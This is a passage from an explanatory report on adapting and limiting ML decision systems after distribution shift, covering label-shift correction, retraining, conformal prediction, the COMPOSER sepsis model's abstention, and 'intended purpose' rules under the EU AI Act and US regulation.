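The correction is wrong if the base rate fell for another reason. Suppose the second hospital has fewer frail patients, but a patient with a given record is as likely to have the condition there as at the first. This is covariate shift, and the original prediction of 0.40 is still right. Lowering it to 0.11 would make doctors underestimate the risk almost fourfold. The base rates are 10% and 2% in both situations, but the hospital can tell which one applies by checking a small sample of patient outcomes. Of 50 patients with an original prediction near 0.40, five or six should have the condition under label shift and about 20 under covariate shift.

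The correction also needs well-calibrated predictions, so it can't be used on scores that aren't probabilities, such as Epic's sepsis score. And it needs the right new base rate. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, estimate this rate from unlabelled cases by updating it after each prediction. In their tests on digits and small photographs, this was more accurate than the leading existing methods. But their method also assumes that cases with a given outcome look the same as before. If they don't, the correction may use a badly wrong base rate, as in the previous section's example of a similar illness.

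### Fine-tuning and retraining

When a model ranks cases poorly, the institution has to change the model. Fine-tuning continues training the existing model on local cases, often changing only some of its weights. Retraining fits a new model from scratch, so it needs the most data and expertise. With a tabular foundation model, an institution can get part of the benefit just by replacing the developer's labelled cases with its own.

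WILDS gives an idea of how much local examples help. For three tasks, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training examples with ones from the new setting, keeping the total about the same.

| Task | Trained without the new setting | Trained with some examples from it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads in photographs | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Land use from satellites, worst region | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | 29.9 | 39.8 |

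Performance rose by 10 to 16 points on tasks where none of the robust methods the researchers tried beat ordinary training.

Many buyers can't retrain a model because the vendor doesn't let them change the weights, although Epic does let hospitals tune version 2 of its sepsis model. Retraining also reproduces any fault in how the outcome was recorded, such as the use of billing codes as a proxy for sepsis.

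### The case against constant updating

Updating a model every month with recent local data can make its predictions unstable, because a month contains few cases. A hospital with 500 patients a month and a true base rate of 2% would expect ten cases but could easily see anywhere from four to 17 by chance. If it applied the prior correction each month, the same original prediction of 0.40 could become 5% in one month and 17% in another, although the true base rate had not changed.

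The model's decisions also affect the data used to retrain it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with certain signs would develop sepsis, and that an alert leads to treatment that prevents half of these cases. The hospital then records only 20 cases per 100. A model retrained on those records estimates such patients' risk at 20%. If the threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, and 40 in 100 develop sepsis again. Duke's team expected this feedback loop with Sepsis Watch, and bail tools have a more severe form of it.

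Frequent updates also make a system hard to check, because it keeps changing. The audit described in the previous section needed 246 flagged cases. A hospital that flags 60 patients a month would take about four months to collect that many, and by then a model updated monthly would have changed several times. A prisoner or student who challenges a score needs to know how the version that produced it worked, but that version may no longer be in use.

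Never updating a model also has drawbacks, as the old sepsis model's extra errors in the Boston study show. A hospital can instead run each new version silently alongside the old one on the same patients, then update on a fixed schedule. It should also keep every old version so that staff can reconstruct a disputed score.

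## Declining unfamiliar cases and limiting a system to its stated use

However well an institution adapts a model, some cases will be unlike anything in its data. Developers can build a model that declines such cases and leaves them to a person, an approach researchers call abstention or selective prediction. An institution can also write down what the system is for and refuse to use it for anything else.

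### Coverage and the error rate among decided cases

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe an abstaining system as two functions. The function f makes a prediction for each case x, and the selection rule g determines whether the system gives it:

output = f(x) if g(x) = 1, or "don't know" if g(x) = 0

The system's **coverage** is the share of cases it decides, φ = E[g(x)]. The error rate among decided cases is

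R = E[L(f(x), y) g(x)] / φ

where L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If a system decides 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its error rate is 16 / 800 = 2%.

Systems that can decline cases usually do so when the model's confidence falls below a set minimum. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a labelled sample to choose a minimum that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases just below a target. They tested this on a network that misclassified 6.5% of small photographs. With a target of 1%, the system classified 79% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. The method guarantees with 99.9% probability that the error rate will stay within the target, but only if the new photographs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. A confidence rule can therefore fail in a new setting, where the model may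 be confident in wrong answers.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, compares each new case with past ones. It needs n reference cases with known outcomes that the developer did not use for training. It also needs a score s that is higher when an answer fits a case worse, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer. For a new case x and a possible answer y, the p-value is

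p(y) = (1 + number of reference cases with a score of at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that a candidate answer fits the new case worse than the true answers fit almost all the reference cases. The system rules out every answer whose p-value is at or below a cut-off, such as 0.05. It can then decide the case if one answer remains and abstain if none or several remain.

Suppose the system compares a possible answer's score for a new case with the scores of 99 reference cases, and rules the answer out if its score is among the five highest of the 100. If the new case and the reference cases are **exchangeable**, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the true answer has at most a 5% chance of being ruled out. This holds even for a bad model, which will rule out fewer answers and abstain more often.

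The 5% applies to all cases, though, not only the decided ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the system might rule out the true answer in 50. If it decides only 400 cases, up to 50 of those decisions, or 12.5%, could be wrong.

Cases from a new setting are usually not exchangeable with the old ones. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on prediction ranges, using data about the noise of aircraft wing sections. Ranges built to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time on similar data, but only 82.2% of the time after an artificial covariate shift.

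Their remedy counts each reference case by the importance weight w(x) defined earlier:

p(y) = (Σ w(xᵢ) over reference cases with a score of at least s(x, y) + w(x)) / (Σ w(xᵢ) over all reference cases + w(x))

With the true weights, the ranges contained the true value 90.8% of the time. The results varied more between trials because the weights were uneven.

In the earlier example of a hospital with more ward patients than the developer's, each emergency patient has a weight of 0.5 and each ward patient a weight of 3. The reference set has 80 emergency patients and 20 ward patients. For a new ward patient, the answer "no sepsis" gets a high score, and only one emergency patient and two ward patients in the reference set have scores at least as high. The ordinary p-value is (1 + 3) / 101 = 0.04, so the system rules out "no sepsis". The weighted p-value is (0.5 + 6 + 3) / (100 + 3) = 0.09,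 so the system does not rule it out. The weighted version is more cautious here because poor fits are more common on the wards, and the new hospital has more ward patients.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift. Neither version helps with concept shift, because the old cases no longer show which answers go with which inputs.

The p-value can also test whether a case is familiar. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use a score for how unusual the input is, without reference to any answer. A cut-off of 0.05 then declines at most 5% of familiar cases on average. It does not guarantee how many unfamiliar cases the test will catch, which depends on the score, and the OOD detection scores described earlier are all imperfect. New cases also share one reference set, so their p-values are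 linked, and an unrepresentative set can distort all of them.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate"

Researchers at the University of California San Diego built this kind of test into a sepsis model called COMPOSER. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe how it assesses each patient every hour:

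1. It gives less weight to a measurement the longer ago staff took it, then condenses the record into a short list of numbers, h.
2. It compares h with two stored sets of training records, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. The score is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between h and the stored records, so an unusual patient scores high.
3. For each set, it calculates a p-value, the share of stored records with a score at least as high as the patient's.
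4. If both p-values are 0.05 or lower, it labels the patient "indeterminate". Otherwise a neural network estimates the risk of sepsis.

The researchers chose the stored records by setting limits on missing data and prediction error, using the limits that worked best on a measure favouring sensitivity. Because the records were selected this way rather than at random, they are tidier than ordinary ones and the 5% guarantee doesn't apply. The p-value instead acts as a tuned filter for poor or unusual data, which may be more useful to a hospital than the exact guarantee. COMPOSER declined between 14% and 25% of patient-hours, depending on the hospital and department.

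The study covered 515,720 patients. The training data came from about 93,000 of them, all from San Diego. The rest belong to the six groups in this table, which gives the positive predictive value (PPV) for hourly predictions.

| Test group | Patients | With sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego intensive care | 3,406 | 22.5% | 0.953 | 38.0% |
| San Diego intensive care, later patients | 3,596 | 20.4% | 0.953 | 35.5% |
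| Emory intensive care | 45,812 | 17.3% | 0.925 | 24.3% |
| San Diego emergency | 19,807 | 8.2% | 0.945 | 20.1% |
| San Diego emergency, later patients | 19,945 | 9.0% | 0.940 | 20.8% |
| Emory emergency | 330,299 | 4.4% | 0.938 | 13.4% |

COMPOSER ranked patients almost as well at Emory, in Georgia, as it did in San Diego. But at the same threshold, its hourly sensitivity was lower in Emory's emergency departments (70.5%) than in San Diego's (78%).

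At Emory, Shashikumar and colleagues also ran a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the plain network, a reduction of 85.5%. At those rates, a 20-bed unit would have about one false alarm an hour with COMPOSER and about six with the plain network. In the emergency department, the reduction was 77.9%.

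The PPV barely changed, however, rising from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care and from 13.0% to 13.4% in the emergency department. The PPV and false-alarm figures are hard to reconcile. With a PPV of 23.0%, the plain network's 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour would imply about 0.088 correct alarms per patient-hour, but only about 3% of the hours counted as septic. The researchers probably counted alarms differently for the two measures, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The plain network also lacked COMPOSER's adjustment for old measurements, which may explain part of the difference. COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's sepsis model in San Diego's intensive care units, but about as many in its emergency departments.

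Abstaining seldom caused COMPOSER to miss septic patients. It declined to make predictions for septic hours about half as often as for non-septic ones. In a typical test group, it declined every septic hour for only 1.1% of septic patients.

### The before-and-after study in San Diego

COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, began alerting nurses in two San Diego emergency departments on December 7, 2022. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Of the later patients, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier period predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alert (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths.

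More than half of that difference depends on the statistical model. The death rate in the earlier period was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's prediction that the death rate would otherwise have risen, which is plausible because the later period was mostly winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse.

The researchers did not randomize patients and had no comparison group from the same months, because both departments used the alert. Deaths fell significantly at the hospital that serves mainly poorer patients, but not at the one that takes the most complicated cases. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that early treatment may not be enough for patients with several other illnesses. They add that staff may have behaved differently because they knew they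 were being observed.

Recorded sepsis cases also rose, from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, so the alert may have led doctors to record milder cases. The study of Epic's alert has the same possible problem. But in this study, patients' organ function at diagnosis was about the same in both periods, which makes that explanation less likely.

The alerts plausibly helped patients by speeding up treatment. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. But the study tested the alert system as a whole, including months of staff training, and didn't compare COMPOSER with a version that lacked the "indeterminate" label, so it can't show whether abstention saved any lives.

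### Certifying an abstaining system after a shift

An institution may want proof that, say, 90% of its system's decisions are correct. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how often a limited number of labelled cases can provide it. Their test certifies a system if an upper confidence limit on its error rate is below the target error rate.

Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10% and the system's true rate is 5%. The system needs 179 decided cases for an 80% chance of passing. To certify 50 groups separately, it needs 450 cases from each group. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, it needs 13,407 per group.

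Priye and colleagues also tested certified systems after a shift, using classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests were out of scope, meaning they fitted no category. When the researchers raised the share of these requests to 30%, the old system's precision (the share of its decisions that were correct) fell to 0.753. The table shows the results of their attempts to restore it to the target of 0.90.

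| Change | Remedy | Precision | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the exact frequencies | 0.935 | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated frequencies | 0.867 | 68.7% |
| 5% concept shift | New labelled cases | 0.913 | 51.7% |
| 10% concept shift | New labelled cases | no certificate | 0% |

Reweighting with exact frequencies met the target, but people would have had to handle more than half of the requests. Institutions seldom know the exact frequencies, and the system missed the target when it used estimates. For concept shift, the researchers turned some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs, so reweighting could not help.

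Monitoring was too slow to protect the people the system had already served. The monitor obtained the true answer for 5% of requests, but it detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The certificate would have stayed in place for most of that period even though it no longer applied.

### Who handles the declined cases

A system that declines a case passes the work to someone else. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of deploying AI agents in companies, notes that the rate of declined cases doesn't show what happens to them. If Robodebt had declined one case in five, compliance officers would have received as many files in five weeks as they used to review in a year.

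People who take over a case may also decide differently because the system declined it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who were short of breath and could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these. On the conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the AI's wrong predictions.

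Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw the message left significantly more sick patients untreated than clinicians working without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

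The experiment used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a real system would make worse choices about when to abstain. The result matters for COMPOSER because a nurse gets no alert for an "indeterminate" patient, just as for a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest subdividing the "indeterminate" label so that, for example, a patient with too many missing measurements gets more laboratory tests.

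Declining cases can also help some groups more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models declined more cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, declining half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. In a test on hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

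A misleading cue can make a model both wrong and confident. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube on an X-ray. It may then confidently clear an untreated patient, whom the hospital most needs to find. A rule that declines only low-confidence cases won't decline that one. When researchers first trained the models with group DRO, abstention improved accuracy for every group, so it seems safest on a model that already serves all groups about equally well.

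A system may also decline cases more often for some groups than for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions and decline about 20% of cases. The models declined 19–22% of cases for each gender, but 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions.

When a system declines unfamiliar cases, people from groups that are rare in its training data may wait longer and depend more on one official's judgement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It favours showing officials every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. That avoids sending some people through a separate process, but officials might follow the flagged predictions anyway, as the clinicians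 followed wrong predictions that had no flag. Sargeant and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether flags lead to better decisions.

### Operational design domains and documentation

A system that abstains calculates for itself whether to decline a case. Engineers of automated vehicles also set limits before the vehicle goes on the road. These limits, called the operational design domain, can cover places, road types and weather. A driverless taxi can compare its position with a map and refuse a trip outside its area without estimating its own confidence.

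A map would not help with the rare road sign that Hodge and colleagues describe, because the sign is inside the vehicle's domain even though the model never learned it. A vehicle therefore needs both a limit that keeps it out of conditions its engineers never tested and monitoring or abstention for unfamiliar cases within that limit.

A good safety record is also evidence mainly about the domain in which the system operated. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared crashes by Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Its result applies to the places and conditions in which the cars drove, and a claim about other conditions would need new evidence.

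Institutions could set similar limits on their own systems. Robodebt's software, for example, could have blocked the calculation of a debt until an officer had recorded the evidence of steady income that the Solicitor-General later said was necessary.

Most systems come with a written description instead. For medical models, researchers have proposed a "model facts" label that states what a model is for, how well it performed and when not to use it. Such a label helps buyers, but like Turnitin's warning about its AI detector, it can't prevent misuse. COMPOSER's test complements a label because the software applies it to every patient.

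### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives legal force to a provider's written description of what its system is for. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company therefore can't advertise a system for one use and disclaim that use in the manual.

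A system's intended purpose largely determines which duties apply under the EU AI Act. The Act treats systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing as high-risk, with some exceptions. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against their intended purpose and state their accuracy and known limits in the instructions.

A deployer, the organisation that uses a system, can take on the provider's duties by putting a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, a company that prompts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could become responsible for testing and documenting the resulting system as if it had built a recruitment tool. Anyone who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk can also take on these duties.

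Deployers of high-risk systems have duties even if they change nothing. They must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign trained people to oversee the system
- make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if they find a serious risk
- keep its logs for at least six months

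The duty on input data comes closest to addressing the problems at hospitals and prisons. A hospital that uses a sepsis alert to find sepsis hasn't changed the alert's purpose, even if the hospital's patients differ greatly from the developer's. The Act does not clearly require the hospital to measure the alert's accuracy on its own patients before using it. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt or a record-matching system like SAVE.

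Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### US rules on medical devices and federal agencies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, which it infers from the maker's labels, advertising and other evidence of intent. A maker that wants to sell the device for a substantially different use generally needs a new authorisation. Doctors may still use the device in other ways, so the rule restricts sellers much more than hospitals. The rule also doesn't require a hospital to test the device on its own patients.

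Under this system, a significant change to a model could require a new application. Since a 2022 change in the law, a company can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" that lists future updates and how the company will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without applying again. Under FDA guidance, the updates should stay within the device's intended use. The plan also commits the company to a test before anyone sees the new results, which is also an argument for updating on a schedule.

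The San Diego hospitals adopted a plan of the same name for COMPOSER. Boussina and colleagues report that staff checked the system's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks and would have retrained it if either had fallen below a set level. Neither had fallen that low by the time the paper was written.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for federal agencies in April 2025, in the same week that DOGE terminated the humanities grants. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards, including testing before use under realistic conditions, an assessment of the system's purpose and data, continued monitoring, and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's model can test it by submitting cases and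 examining the answers.

This is close to the labelled pilot that would have exposed the errors in the grant list. But agencies' own officials can waive the requirements, and the guidance covers only AI, so a hand-written debt rule could again go untested.

### Purposes broad enough to exclude nothing

A vendor can get around all these rules by stating a very broad purpose. For example, "supports clinical decisions for adult patients" would cover every hospital where the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed badly. General-purpose chatbots are the clearest case, because their makers sell them for almost any task that involves text.

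Lawmakers can answer that a broader purpose should require more evidence. A provider that must prove its system is accurate for its stated purpose has more to prove if that purpose covers every hospital. Driving engineers reason the same way. Hodge and colleagues note that the domain of a fully autonomous car is the whole real world, so its makers would need evidence for all of it. The weakness of this answer is that regulators may accept average accuracy. A sepsis model could meet an overall standard across 50 hospitals and still be close to guessing at five of them.

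A better safeguard is to write the purpose as conditions that someone can check for each case. Duke's Sepsis Watch, for example, passed its test in Ohio on adults in the first 36 hours of a visit that began in the emergency department. Hospital software could enforce those conditions automatically, but it could not enforce a purpose such as "detects sepsis early", which excludes no patient. A buyer can ask the vendor to name some cases that the stated purpose excludes and explain how the system would recognise them.

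Some limits are harder to express this way. No field in a student's file shows whether an essay is plainly written, and a tax record doesn't show whether a person's pay was steady. In these cases, the institution has to collect the missing evidence before it uses the system's answer, or leave the case to a person who can collect it.
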